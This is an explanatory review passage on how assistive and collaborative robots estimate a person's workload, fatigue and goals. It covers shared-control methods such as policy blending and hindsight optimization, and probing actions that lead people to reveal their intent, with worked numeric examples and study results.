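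*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) recommends giving the predictor the robot's planned movements as well as the signals from the person, so that it can estimate how the person will respond to each plan. As in the simulated merge, the training data has to show people responding to the robot, including when the robot moves the wrong way. Running transformers in real time with well-calibrated uncertainty is still difficult, according to the review.

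## Estimating workload, attention and fatigue during the task

A woman who reaches slowly and unevenly for the tea mug may be tired, struggling with the joystick, watching the kettle, or undecided about what she wants. A robot that tracks only her goal would respond the same way in each case.

*Workload* is how much of a person's mental or physical capacity the task is using at the moment. *Attention* is where she directs that capacity. *Fatigue* is a loss of capacity that follows sustained effort and fades with rest. A person can be overloaded while rested and attentive, or exhausted while doing an easy job.

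If a worker's workload is high, the robot can slow down or simplify what it asks of her. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) suggests a slower or smoother handover if a worker keeps hesitating, and a simpler sequence of steps if her attention keeps switching. If she is looking elsewhere, the robot can wait, warn her or keep further away. The system in *PRO-MIND* (2024) adjusts the safety zones around a worker according to estimates of her attention and mental effort. If she is tired, the robot can take over a step. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes systems that move tasks to the robot when a worker's estimated fatigue passes a limit and return them after the worker recovers.

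Her pushes are also weaker evidence of her goal when she is tired. If the robot halves β in the three-push example to allow for this, the first push to the left makes it 73% sure she wants the tea, instead of 88%.

### What researchers measure instead

No instrument measures workload, attention or fatigue directly, so researchers check their estimates against a substitute.

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. *MultiPhysio-HRC* (Bussolan, Baraldo et al., 2025) used it to label recordings of people taking apart e-bike batteries with and without a robot. *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (Khan, Asadi et al., 2026) points out that people have to stop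 working to answer, may misremember how hard they were trying, and use rating scales differently from one another. A single score for a whole task also cannot show when the load peaked, for example when a screw jammed.

Khan and colleagues instead labeled workload by the difficulty of the task. Their participants drove in a simulator while doing a memory test called the n-back, in which they compared each item they heard with the one *n* steps earlier. A larger *n* was labeled as a higher workload. The label is the same for everyone, so a driver who has given up on the hardest version is still labeled as having a high workload.

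Researchers can also induce the state they want to estimate. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (2026), nine people moved cups with a robot's help before and after tiring themselves by lifting weights. A good estimator should find that they can do less in the second round.

The substitute measures do not always agree. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) reports that heat increased people's involuntary bodily responses without changing how well they did the task. The researchers see this as evidence of hidden strain, but a robot that slowed down in response might be reacting only to the room's temperature.

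### Signals and what else changes them

| Signal | What it is supposed to show | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, and variation in the time between beats | Stress or mental effort | Physical exertion, breathing, caffeine |
| Skin conductance | Arousal | Room temperature, slow drift during a session |
| Pupil size | Mental effort | Brightness |
| EEG | Mental effort or drowsiness | Blinks, jaw and head movements |
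| Near-infrared brain imaging | Mental effort, through blood oxygen at the front of the brain | Blood flow in the scalp; the response also lags by several seconds |
| Gaze | What the person is attending to | People can look at something without noticing it |
| Muscle activity (EMG) | Physical effort and fatigue | Where the electrodes sit, rapid changes in effort |
| Task performance | Overload or fatigue | Skill, and extra effort that hides the strain |

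Designers can correct for some of these influences. Chen, Yang and Deng (2026), in *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, estimated the workload of 24 people guiding a robot arm along a drawn path. They combined skin conductance with measures of how jerkily people moved and how much they corrected the arm sideways. They allowed for temperature by measuring each person's resting skin conductance in the same room conditions, and for drift by giving skin conductance less weight as the task went on.

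The estimate correlated positively with pupil size, averaged over 30-second blocks, in 23 of the 24 people. The average correlation was only 0.31, where 1 would mean that the two ranked every block in the same order. A neural network did about as well, at 0.31. The estimate therefore contains some information about nearly everybody, but too little for a robot to rely on it from one moment to the next.

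### A model of muscle fatigue

Physical fatigue is easier to model because muscles produce an electrical signal when they work. *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that holds one end of a saw while a person holds the other. The robot takes over the hard work when the person tires.

Electrodes record the activity of two shoulder muscles. The program divides each signal by the strongest one the person can produce, which gives an activity level *A* between 0 and 1. It then updates a fatigue index *V* for each muscle, also between 0 and 1:

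$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \begin{cases} (1-V)\,A/C & \text{if } A \ge 0.1 \\ -0.5\,V/C & \text{if } A < 0.1 \end{cases}$$

The index rises faster when the muscle works harder, and falls when activity drops below 10% of the maximum. A muscle with a larger capacity, *C*, tires more slowly. To find *C*, the researchers asked each person to hold a steady effort *A* until it became too uncomfortable, after *T* seconds. They assumed that *V* had then reached 0.993, which gives *C* = *AT*/4.96. They measured *C* at 20% and 50% of maximum effort and took the average.

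Suppose a man can hold 50% effort for two minutes and 20% effort for five. Both give a *C* of 12.1. If he saws at a steady 20%, his fatigue index reaches 0.3 after about 22 seconds. If he then relaxes, the index halves every 17 seconds. The recovery time is especially uncertain, because the researchers chose the recovery rate of 0.5 without measuring it.

At first the robot follows the person's lead, yielding while he pulls the saw and stiffening to pull it back, and learns the motion and rhythm. When the index for either muscle reaches 0.3, the robot stays stiff and drives the saw itself, and he only has to steady his end. In a second task, polishing a surface, the robot learns how hard to press from the person and takes over the pressing, while he still decides where to polish.

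Four men tried the system. After the robot took over, their average muscle activity fell from 19% to 6% of maximum when sawing and from 17% to 5% when polishing. This drop was expected because the robot was now doing the heavy part. A robot that took over after a fixed time might have reduced their effort just as much, so the experiment does not show that the fatigue estimate picked a better moment.

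The researchers had first tried a standard measure of fatigue, the gradual shift of the muscle signal towards lower frequencies. It works for steady effort but gave erratic results for sawing, where effort changes quickly. Their own model handles those changes, but it needs a new measurement of maximum effort each time someone reattaches the electrodes, and it covers only muscles with electrodes on them. *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes a later system that estimates the fatigue of individual muscles using a detailed model of the arm.

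### Accuracy on new people

Systems that classify mental workload are often less accurate when tested on people who were not in the training data. Khan and colleagues used a headset to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 38 people as they drove through heavy rain on a simulated motorway at night. A neural network used the readings to classify which of three versions of the n-back memory task the driver was doing.

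When the researchers divided the recordings at random, the network classified up to 96% of 10-second pieces correctly. But this put pieces from the same driver in both the training and test data, so the network could learn that driver's patterns. When the pieces overlapped in time, accuracy rose above 99%, because the test data repeated parts of the training data.

The best version of the network, which used 20-second pieces of data, was right 56% of the time on drivers who weren't in its training data, compared with 33% for random guessing. The 56% is probably optimistic, since it is the best result from dozens of combinations of settings.

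Other signals have the same problem. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) tested classifiers on wearable-sensor data from people left out of the training. Average accuracy was 71% on a dataset about stress and exercise, 63% on one about exams and 50% on one about mental workload. In Bussolan and colleagues' recordings, the F1 score for classifying workload into three levels was about 0.4 on new people, whether the system used brain activity, voice, or heart, skin, breathing and muscle signals. The researchers had scaled each person's data by that person's highest and lowest values, which a robot would not have when it first met someone.

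Calibrating the system for each user would probably help, but many of the recordings come from a narrow group of people. For example, the participants in *GAZELOAD A Multimodal Eye-Tracking Dataset for Mental Workload in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) were healthy adults of similar ages in one university laboratory. A system that worked for all of them might still misread an older factory worker.

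### Whether adapting to the estimate helps

A rough estimate could still be useful if the robot's response made the work easier. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 people who operated two robot arms by moving a pair of handles. Ten had no help. Another ten got help when a geometric rule triggered it. For the last ten, the system estimated their state from their heart signals, arm movements and video of their faces. It helped when the estimated probability that they were tired, frustrated, stressed or sad stayed above a threshold for a second. In both assisted groups, help meant that one arm moved to the next object by itself.

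Afterwards, participants watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt. The hardest task was putting test tubes into a rack.

| | No help | Help by rule | Help by estimated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled focused or happy | 57% | 71% | 79% |
| Labelled tired, frustrated, stressed or sad | 13% | 9% | 11% |
| Average share of test-tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Mental workload on test-tube task (0–10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
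| Feeling of control (0–10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

People who got help based on their state felt more focused and more in control. But they completed less of the hardest task than either other group, and rated it slightly more demanding. With only ten people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

It is also doubtful that people felt better because of the estimates. The system identified the person's state correctly only 26% of the time. Since people were focused for most of the task, a program that always answered "focused" would probably have been right more than half the time. The participants were so focused on the camera view that they missed the on-screen messages that help was starting, and sometimes worked against the arm.

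*A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a study in which a robot adjusted its speed to the user's stress and pace. Users were less stressed than with a robot that kept a constant speed or matched only their pace, and productivity stayed good. *Towards Proactive Support for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Jena, 2025) reports better performance and lower mental workload in a simulated search-and-rescue task with a system that used gaze to estimate what people were focusing on. That system also responded to gestures, so the improvement may not have come from the estimate of attention.

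In *Adaptive Robot Mediated Upper Limb Training Using Electromyogram Based Muscle Fatigue Indicators*, Thacham-Poyil, Steuber and Amirabdollahian (2020) used signs of fatigue in muscle signals from 30 healthy people to adjust the difficulty of arm exercises, which made the training sessions longer. Longer sessions are useful for rehabilitation, but in a factory the aim would be to reduce strain.

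### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector far better than these would raise many false alarms if fatigue were rare. Suppose a worker is fatigued 5% of the time, and the detector raises an alarm in 90% of those moments (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 90% of the others (its specificity).

In 1,000 moments, the worker is fatigued in 50, and the detector correctly flags 45 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

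The robot could wait for two alarms in a row. If the detector's errors were independent, 81% of double alarms would be right, but errors usually persist. For example, if a worker's heart is beating fast from climbing the stairs, the next reading will probably be wrong too. Liang and colleagues require one second of continuous evidence, which filters out brief glitches but not errors of this kind.

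Taking account of what the worker has been doing helps more. After two hours of heavy lifting, the worker might be fatigued 40% of the time, and 86% of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. As in a handover, the robot should also need more confidence before a more disruptive response, such as taking a tool out of the worker's hand. If it took the tool away wrongly twice for every time it was right, people would soon switch it off.

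### Monitoring drivers

Most people encounter this technology in cars. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required every new car to have a drowsiness warning since July 2024, and set July 2026 as the date for adding a distraction warning. Drowsiness systems commonly look for changes in steering and lane-keeping. Distraction systems use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. At 50 km/h or more, they have to warn a driver who looks away from the road for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in their lap.

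A camera like this could have detected that the test operator in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was looking at a phone. It is less useful when a driver is looking at the road but not paying attention to it. Khan and colleagues note that drivers under heavy mental load can miss signals and pedestrians. Such drivers may be looking straight ahead. Drivers can also take many short glances at a phone without reaching the time limit.

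Systems sold to the public have missed much more obvious inattention. In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested 14 partly automated driving systems and rated 11 poor for safeguards against inattention and misuse.

### Workers under observation

The EU regulation also requires the warning systems to process the data inside the car, delete it immediately afterwards and keep it from third parties. A factory has more reason to keep such data. Peternel and colleagues suggest that an employer could protect both health and productivity by using estimated fatigue to decide when to take a worker off the production line. A worker who is removed could also lose pay or a promotion, and with the detector in the example, about two-thirds of the decisions to remove someone would be wrong.

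Heart and brain recordings can also reveal illness, pregnancy or medication, which have nothing to do with the task. Because the classifiers work much better on people they were trained on, employers who want accurate estimates have a reason to collect and store more of this data about each worker.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion. Liang and colleagues' system estimates both fatigue and sadness from the same video of a person's face, so an employer who installed it for a permitted purpose could also use it to infer emotions illegally.

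## Giving help while the goal is still uncertain

The robot's inferences about the woman with the joystick don't help her until it moves the arm, and it often does that before it can be sure which mug she wants.

### Mixing two commands

Many assistive robots use a predict-then-act design. The robot picks the most probable goal, works out how it would reach that goal alone, and helps with that one. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as *policy blending*, in which the arm carries out a weighted mixture of two commands:

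$$a = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,r$$

Here *u* is the user's command, *r* is the robot's command for the predicted goal, and α is the robot's share of control, from zero (the user steers alone) to one (the robot steers alone). Usually α rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction. That confidence can come from the belief or from a cruder measure such as distance. For example, a designer might set α to zero when the arm is 20 centimetres or more from the nearest object, and let it rise steadily to one as the arm reaches the object. The robot would then have half the control at 10 centimetres.

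How quickly α should rise depends on the task. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, had people steer a robot to grasp objects from a table and varied how aggressively it helped, how hard the task was and whether its prediction was right. According to *Assistive Teleoperation*, which summarises the results, people wanted aggressive help on hard tasks and timid help when the robot had predicted the wrong goal. On easy tasks, some liked the small gain in speed and others preferred to stay in control. These preferences are difficult to turn into a setting because the robot cannot reliably detect when its prediction is wrong.

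### Too little help, or an unsafe mixture

When α rises with confidence, the robot does little while the goal is unclear, which some designers want. In a study with 12 people moving a cursor, Farhadi and colleagues report that their system's assistance level averaged 0.28 while the goal was ambiguous and 0.74 once the system was confident. They argue that holding back lets users explore their options without fighting the system. But both mugs are in front of the woman, so the robot would help her by moving forward, whichever one she wants.

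Blending can also turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose a kettle 12 centimetres wide stands in the way. She steers to pass 10 centimetres to the left of its centre, and the robot plans to pass 10 centimetres to the right. Any mixture in which the robot's share is between 20% and 80% hits the kettle. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, call this the disagreement dilemma and credit the point to a 2015 paper by Trautman.

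Some robots hand back control when the user's command differs from their own by more than a set limit. That would avoid the kettle, but a large difference may come from a tremor or a noisy joystick rather than a real disagreement. Song and colleagues also note that there is no principled way to set the limit.

### Averaging the cost over the belief

Javdani and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the robot should not pick a goal at all until it has to. They treat the task as a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a model of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot knows where the gripper is but not which goal *g* she has, so it plans from its belief *b*. The lowest total cost it can expect is

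$$V(b,s)=\min_a\Big[\sum_g b(g)\,C_g(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\,V(b',s')\Big]$$

where $C_g(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action *a* if her goal is *g*, *s′* is the next situation, and *b′* is the belief after her next command.

The last term makes this very hard to solve. To compute it, the robot would have to consider every command she might give, the belief each would produce, its own best response, her next command, and so on. With three possible pushes per step, ten steps give 59,049 sequences, which the robot would have to consider for each of its own plans.

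*Hindsight optimization* avoids this by assuming that the robot will learn her goal immediately after its next action. From then on, it would only have to pay the ordinary cost-to-go for a known goal, $V_g(s')$. Putting that in place of the last term gives

$$Q(b,s,a)=\sum_g b(g)\,\big[C_g(s,a)+V_g(s')\big]=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

The robot scores how well each action would serve each possible goal, averages each action's scores weighted by the probability it assigns to each goal, and takes the action with the highest average. It repeats the calculation after the person's next command.

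The robot plans as if the user will reveal her goal one step later. She won't, but she keeps steering, which gives the robot more evidence. Because the robot expects to learn the goal anyway, it never moves just to find out what she wants, and deliberate probing needs a different method. Javdani and colleagues saw the absence of probing as an advantage, because they expected users to find it frustrating to be probed.

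The researchers also simplified the cost calculation by having the robot assume that the person will stop steering and that it will finish the reach alone. A mistake in the robot's model of the person can therefore distort its belief about her goal, but not the cost attached to each goal. To keep the robot from ignoring her commands, the researchers added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the arm's movement and her command.

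### When to stop going forward

Suppose the remaining cost is 4 if the arm heads for the mug she wants and 9 if it heads for the other one, because it then has to back out and go around. If the arm moves forward between the mugs, the remaining cost is 5 either way. If *p* is the probability that she wants the tea, heading for the tea has an average remaining cost of 4*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − 5*p*.

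| Belief in tea | Head for the tea | Head for the coffee | Move forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 8.5 | 5 |

Moving forward is the best choice until the probability that she wants one particular mug passes 80%. A robot that always acted on the likeliest goal would turn towards the tea at 51% and incur an average penalty of 6.45. A robot that waited for 80% confidence before helping would avoid that mistake, but until then she would have to move the arm forward herself.

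The 80% threshold comes from the costs, so it changes with the scene. If something fragile stood between the mugs and raised the cost of a wrong turn from 9 to 14, the robot would keep going forward until it was 90% sure. The robot's model of the person also affects when it turns. After one push to the left in the earlier three-push example, the robot's 88% belief in tea would be enough to turn the arm, but the 73% it reached when it allowed for fatigue would not.

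This advantage requires a movement that suits both goals. Once the gripper is directly between the mugs, there isn't one, and Javdani and colleagues show that their method then behaves much like blending, giving more help as the robot becomes more confident.

Averaging the costs doesn't rule out an unsafe mixture either. With their simple cost, the arm in effect adds a pull towards each mug to her command, weighted by its belief that she wants that mug. Because this cost ignores obstacles, the combined movement could still hit the kettle.

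### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer an arm towards a canteen, a block and a cup. After some practice, each person grasped every object once with hindsight optimization and once with blending. Half used blending first. The researchers did not tell the participants how either system worked.

People grasped the objects significantly faster and with significantly less joystick input when they used hindsight optimization. They recognised that it was faster but still tended to prefer blending. They rated whether they would like to use each system, giving blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. On a direct comparison, where 1 meant blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant hindsight optimization, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant with ten people,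 but the researchers had expected the faster system to be more popular.

One participant said that hindsight optimization took more practice but became a little faster, then added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own". Recordings of the joystick input show that some people who liked the method let the arm move mostly on its own and only corrected its direction. Some who preferred blending kept steering against the arm, probably because it was approaching the object in a way they would not have chosen. At least one of them was still faster with hindsight optimization.

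The blending system based its confidence on distance, so it gave no help at the starting position, while hindsight optimization began helping immediately. The experiment therefore compared early and late help as much as it compared two ways of handling uncertainty. Blending might have been faster if the system had based its confidence on its belief about the goal.

In work published in 2017, the same group added a feeding task, in which users steered a robot arm to pick up food. The predict-then-act robot, unlike one using hindsight optimization, had to reach a confidence threshold before it could help. This took 29.4 seconds on average, and the robot helped during only 31% of the task.

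The group also tested gift-wrapping with 28 participants. The person and the robot did separate jobs using the same boxes, and the robot had to avoid the box the person was about to use. With hindsight optimization, people spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often than with a predict-then-act method. To see why, suppose the robot believes there is a 50% chance that the person will reach for box A, 45% for B and 5% for C. A robot that considers only the likeliest goal will avoid A but may go for B. A robot that considers all three probabilities would choose C, where a collision is least likely.

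Across these studies, the group reports that hindsight optimization helped people reach their goals faster and with less input than predict-then-act methods. But the results for total times and preferences were mixed.

### Learning how to help

Hindsight optimization must be given a list of goals, a human model and a cost function for each goal in advance. Researchers have since tried to learn some or all of these. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, covers 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 32 used blending and 20 used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a reward. The use of reinforcement learning grew sharply in 2024, while only three papers used large language models. Forty-one papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among studies with at least two was ten, so the grasping study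 was typical in size.

In deep reinforcement learning designs from 2018 onwards, a neural network learns how to respond to the user's commands without the designer having to specify how people behave. Song and colleagues point out that the network usually needs a lot of practice with a person at the controls. Some researchers train it on simulated users instead, which brings back assumptions about people. Others train the robot to do the task while keeping its movements within a set distance of the user's command, which assumes that the command is roughly right.

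In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) kept the list of goals but had the robot learn what the joystick should do. The user controls an arm with seven joints using a joystick that moves in two directions. While the robot is unsure which piece of food the user wants, pushing left or right moves the arm between pieces. Once it is confident, the same pushes adjust the fork for cutting or scooping. The robot learns both uses from demonstrations of the task, so it needs examples of everything the user might want to do with the food.

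Jeon and colleagues also worked out how a robot that assists strongly can trap someone. In their system, the pull towards a predicted goal grows with distance, like a spring. Suppose the robot is certain that the woman wants the tea, and her strongest push balances the pull when the gripper is 5 centimetres from the tea. The coffee is 10 centimetres from the tea, so she cannot reach the coffee unless the robot changes its belief. To prevent this, they reward the network during training for letting the user move the gripper towards every goal with the joystick, however confident the robot is.

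### RT-V2 compared with hindsight optimization

Robot Trajectron V2 (RT-V2), the 2025 system by Song and colleagues, learns to predict where a user wants to go from the path so far and a map of obstacles and possible goals. It predicts several routes, which lets it choose one on the user's side of an obstacle instead of averaging left and right. It then combines the predicted movement with the user's command:

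$$\text{movement} = \text{prediction} + K\,(\text{command} - \text{prediction}), \qquad K=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ measures how uncertain the prediction is, and $\sigma_u^2$ measures how noisy the controls are. If the two are equal, the command and the prediction count equally. If the prediction's uncertainty is a ninth of the noise, the command gets 10% of the weight. The system also rejects movements that would cause a collision.

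The researchers trained the system on 900,000 simulated routes. In 100 test runs without a user, a network that only imitated these routes reached a goal 28 times. Adding reinforcement learning in an imagined version of the environment raised this to 93, and adding collision checks raised it to 100.

Twenty-six people then used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot past obstacles, 20 times with each of three methods. The hindsight optimization system included a force that pushed the robot away from obstacles. In separate tests, monkeys with brain implants steered a simulated robot with and without RT-V2.

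| Test | No assistance | Hindsight optimization | RT-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: reached the goal | 94.6% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| People: hit an obstacle | 5.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| People: ran out of moves | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Two monkeys, fixed obstacle: success | 42.0% | – | 71.5% |
| One monkey, obstacle appears on the way: success | 57.1% | – | 79.4% |
| One monkey, target moves on the way: success | 79.7% | – | 67.4% |

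People finished faster with RT-V2 than with either alternative. Nineteen people preferred it, and only one preferred hindsight optimization, which others described as "too present" and "too aggressive". Hindsight optimization sometimes pulled the robot towards the wrong goal, or held it at one goal when the user was only passing through on the way to another. People felt less safe with hindsight optimization than with no assistance, although they hit obstacles about as often with both.

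Hindsight optimization did poorly here, but this may not be a fair test of the original method. The version tested inferred the goal from the robot's past path, so it may have counted the robot's own movements as evidence, which is the feedback error Javdani and colleagues warned against. The repelling force also made the robot bounce around in narrow passages.

In the monkey experiments, RT-V2 helped a great deal with steering around an obstacle, which is difficult with a noisy brain signal. But when the target moved after the robot had covered about half the distance, RT-V2 had often already assigned a high probability to the old target. It treated the monkey's attempt to turn as noise and overrode it, so the monkey did better without help.

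People had the same problem in the 2.7% of trials they failed to finish. The training routes came from a route-planning program, and RT-V2 sometimes blocked people from going around an obstacle by a route the program would not have taken. The researchers believe that training on each user's own movements would prevent this, but collecting enough of them would be expensive and may be impractical for someone whose movements are slow and tiring.

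### Speed and control

Users clearly want more than to finish sooner. Javdani and colleagues note that in earlier studies where people preferred to keep control, giving it up had not saved them any time. In the grasping study it did save time, and people still tended to prefer the slower system. The robot's cost function rewarded it for reaching the object and for staying close to the user's command, but apparently did not capture how it feels when the arm one is controlling moves unexpectedly.

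Users have made similar complaints about newer systems. In 2026, Fu and colleagues compared their new system with plain joystick control and other assistants. Of the 12 users, 11 preferred the new system and one preferred the plain joystick. Users said that one of the other assistants, SAPS, "often resisted their inputs", and eight ranked it last. They said that another, Casper, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

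People who depend on an assistive arm may judge the trade-off differently from students and roboticists. *SARI* (2022) cites surveys in which disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control. This preference doesn't determine how much control the robot should have. One answer is to let users decide. In Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project, people with and without spinal cord injuries adjusted how the robot shared control with them.

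### Users who adapt to the help

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that they assume help does not change how people steer, but it did change how some of their own participants steered. One let the robot arm handle one direction of movement and did not steer along it in any of three trials.

In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested the assumption. Twenty-four people, mostly students, used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles. They played once without assistance, once with their commands and the computer's mixed equally, and once with the computer doing all the steering and using their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted. They popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance, but their key presses dropped significantly only when the computer did all the steering.

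Their strategies changed as well. Without help, they described tricks for controlling the ball, such as moving along diagonals, but with the mixture, many steered towards a group of bubbles and left the details to the computer. In a second experiment, in a public place, people used a robot arm to pick up a cup while the "assistance" pulled the arm towards the wrong goals. They learned to compensate for the pull and still picked up the cup.

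Compensation of this kind can mislead the robot. Suppose the woman wants the coffee and pushes right, so the robot is 88% confident that she wants it. The arm swings further right than she expected, so she nudges it left to line up with the handle. A robot that assumes she steers as if she were alone takes the nudge as evidence for the tea, and its belief returns to 50-50 between the two. If she trusts the arm and lets go, the robot gets almost no evidence, even though she is happy with what it is doing.

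Javdani and colleagues suggest modelling the interaction as a game in which each side takes account of the other. Aronson and Short suggest treating the assistance as part of the machine the person is learning to control, which makes it important for the person to see the robot's current estimate of their goal. Farhadi and colleagues' cursor system showed users the goal it predicted and how much it was helping, and the researchers credit this for some of the favourable feedback. RT-V2 still treats the user's behaviour as fixed, which its developers list among its main limitations.

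## Acting or asking so that the person reveals the goal

A robot that uses hindsight optimization never accepts a penalty to learn the person's goal, because it assumes that the goal is about to become clear anyway. Suppose the arm can either move straight forward between the mugs or also swing slightly towards the tea to see whether the woman pushes back. The swing adds a penalty of 0.2 whichever mug she wants, so the arm would never make it, even if her reaction were the only way to find out which one she wants.

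### Putting a number on learning

A designer who wants the arm to consider the swing has to give learning a value. The usual starting point is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_g b(g)\,\log_2 b(g)$$

At even odds between two mugs the entropy is 1 bit, and when the robot is certain it is zero. *Information gain* is the drop in entropy the robot can expect from an action *a* and the person's response to it:

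$$IG(a) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(b')]$$

where *b′* is the belief after the response.

In the three-push example, starting from even odds, the woman has a 75.5% chance of pushing left or right next. Either push would make the robot 88% sure which mug she wants and leave 0.53 bits of entropy. If she pushes straight, the robot learns nothing, so the expected gain is 0.36 bits. If the robot first moved the gripper to a spot where the penalty for wasteful pushes was twice as large, the human model would give those pushes a lower probability, and the expected gain from her next push would rise to 0.77 bits.

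In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a robot maximise information gain plus its ordinary task reward multiplied by a weight λ, which they chose by experiment. The robot spends its time testing people when λ is small and watching them when λ is large.

### Testing another driver

Their robot was a simulated car that had to work out whether a nearby driver was attentive or distracted. For each plan it considers, the car predicts how each kind of driver would respond. As in the simulated merge, the model assumes that the driver knows the car's plan in advance and chooses the best response to it, balancing a few aims that include avoiding collisions. Dragan explains that the group used this simplification because treating the two as players in a game, each reasoning about the other, would take too long to compute and would usually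 have several solutions. When the driver responds, the car uses the Boltzmann rule to update its belief about whether the driver is attentive or distracted.

The researchers learned a general driver model from simulator recordings. They then created the distracted driver model by hand, making collisions matter less, rather than learning it from recordings of distracted people.

The planner found the car's tests, without anyone programming them, by looking for moves to which attentive and distracted drivers would respond differently. On a highway, the car edged into the driver's lane or braked slightly in front of a driver who was following it. At an intersection, it crept forward. An attentive driver should react to these moves, while a distracted one should carry on. A passive version of the car stayed in its lane or waited, so it observed little difference between the two kinds of driver.

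Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Averaged across the probing and passive cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 66% when the driver was attentive and 34% when the driver was distracted. The probing car was significantly more accurate in both cases. When a driver was distracted, the probing car moved back into its own lane, braked less, or reversed to make room at the intersection.

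This test was fairly easy, with only two possible states and a strong distraction. It measured the car's belief but not whether the car drove any better as a result. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, reports that probing also improved efficiency.

Watching a person can fail to reveal their goal even when the robot has plenty of time. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following a robot car doing 20. After 50 seconds of watching, the robot car's best estimate of the driver's preferred speed was 19.86 metres per second, roughly its own speed. When it alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, its estimate was 23.56.

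### Leaving the revealing step to the person

A robot can also prompt a person to reveal their goal without provoking them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* gives the example of a person and a robot gathering ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the last shared ingredient but puts nothing in the salad bowl or the stew pan. The person then has to choose where to put the kale, which reveals the dish they want to make.

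The researchers call such a situation a *critical decision point*, meaning one in which people with different goals would take different next actions. They measure it by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

$$M(s,h) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(\cdot \mid s,h),\; \bar\pi_j(\cdot \mid s,h)\big)$$

Here *h* is the history of the task so far, and $\bar\pi_i$ gives the probability of each next action under goal *i*, averaged over the ways of reaching that goal. *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, for example on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the two mugs, the three-push table gives a disagreement of 0.58, and doubling the penalty for wasteful pushes raises it to 0.85.

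Unlike information gain, this measure ignores how sure the robot already is. The disagreement over the mugs stays at 0.58 even when the robot is 99.8% sure that the woman wants tea. The researchers consider this an advantage, because the robot does not keep exploring whatever it is unsure about. But a situation can also score highly because it separates two very unlikely goals.

The cooking robot plans four steps ahead, alternating its own steps with the person's. It considers the five most likely actions at each step, which gives 625 possible futures. It takes the first step of the best one, waits for the person to act, and plans again. A neural network trained on 300,000 simulated action sequences estimates the probability of each recipe.

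The robot also favours steps that many recipes share, such as collecting water, since these steps are rarely wasted if it has guessed the wrong recipe. Once the robot has done them, the person is left with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

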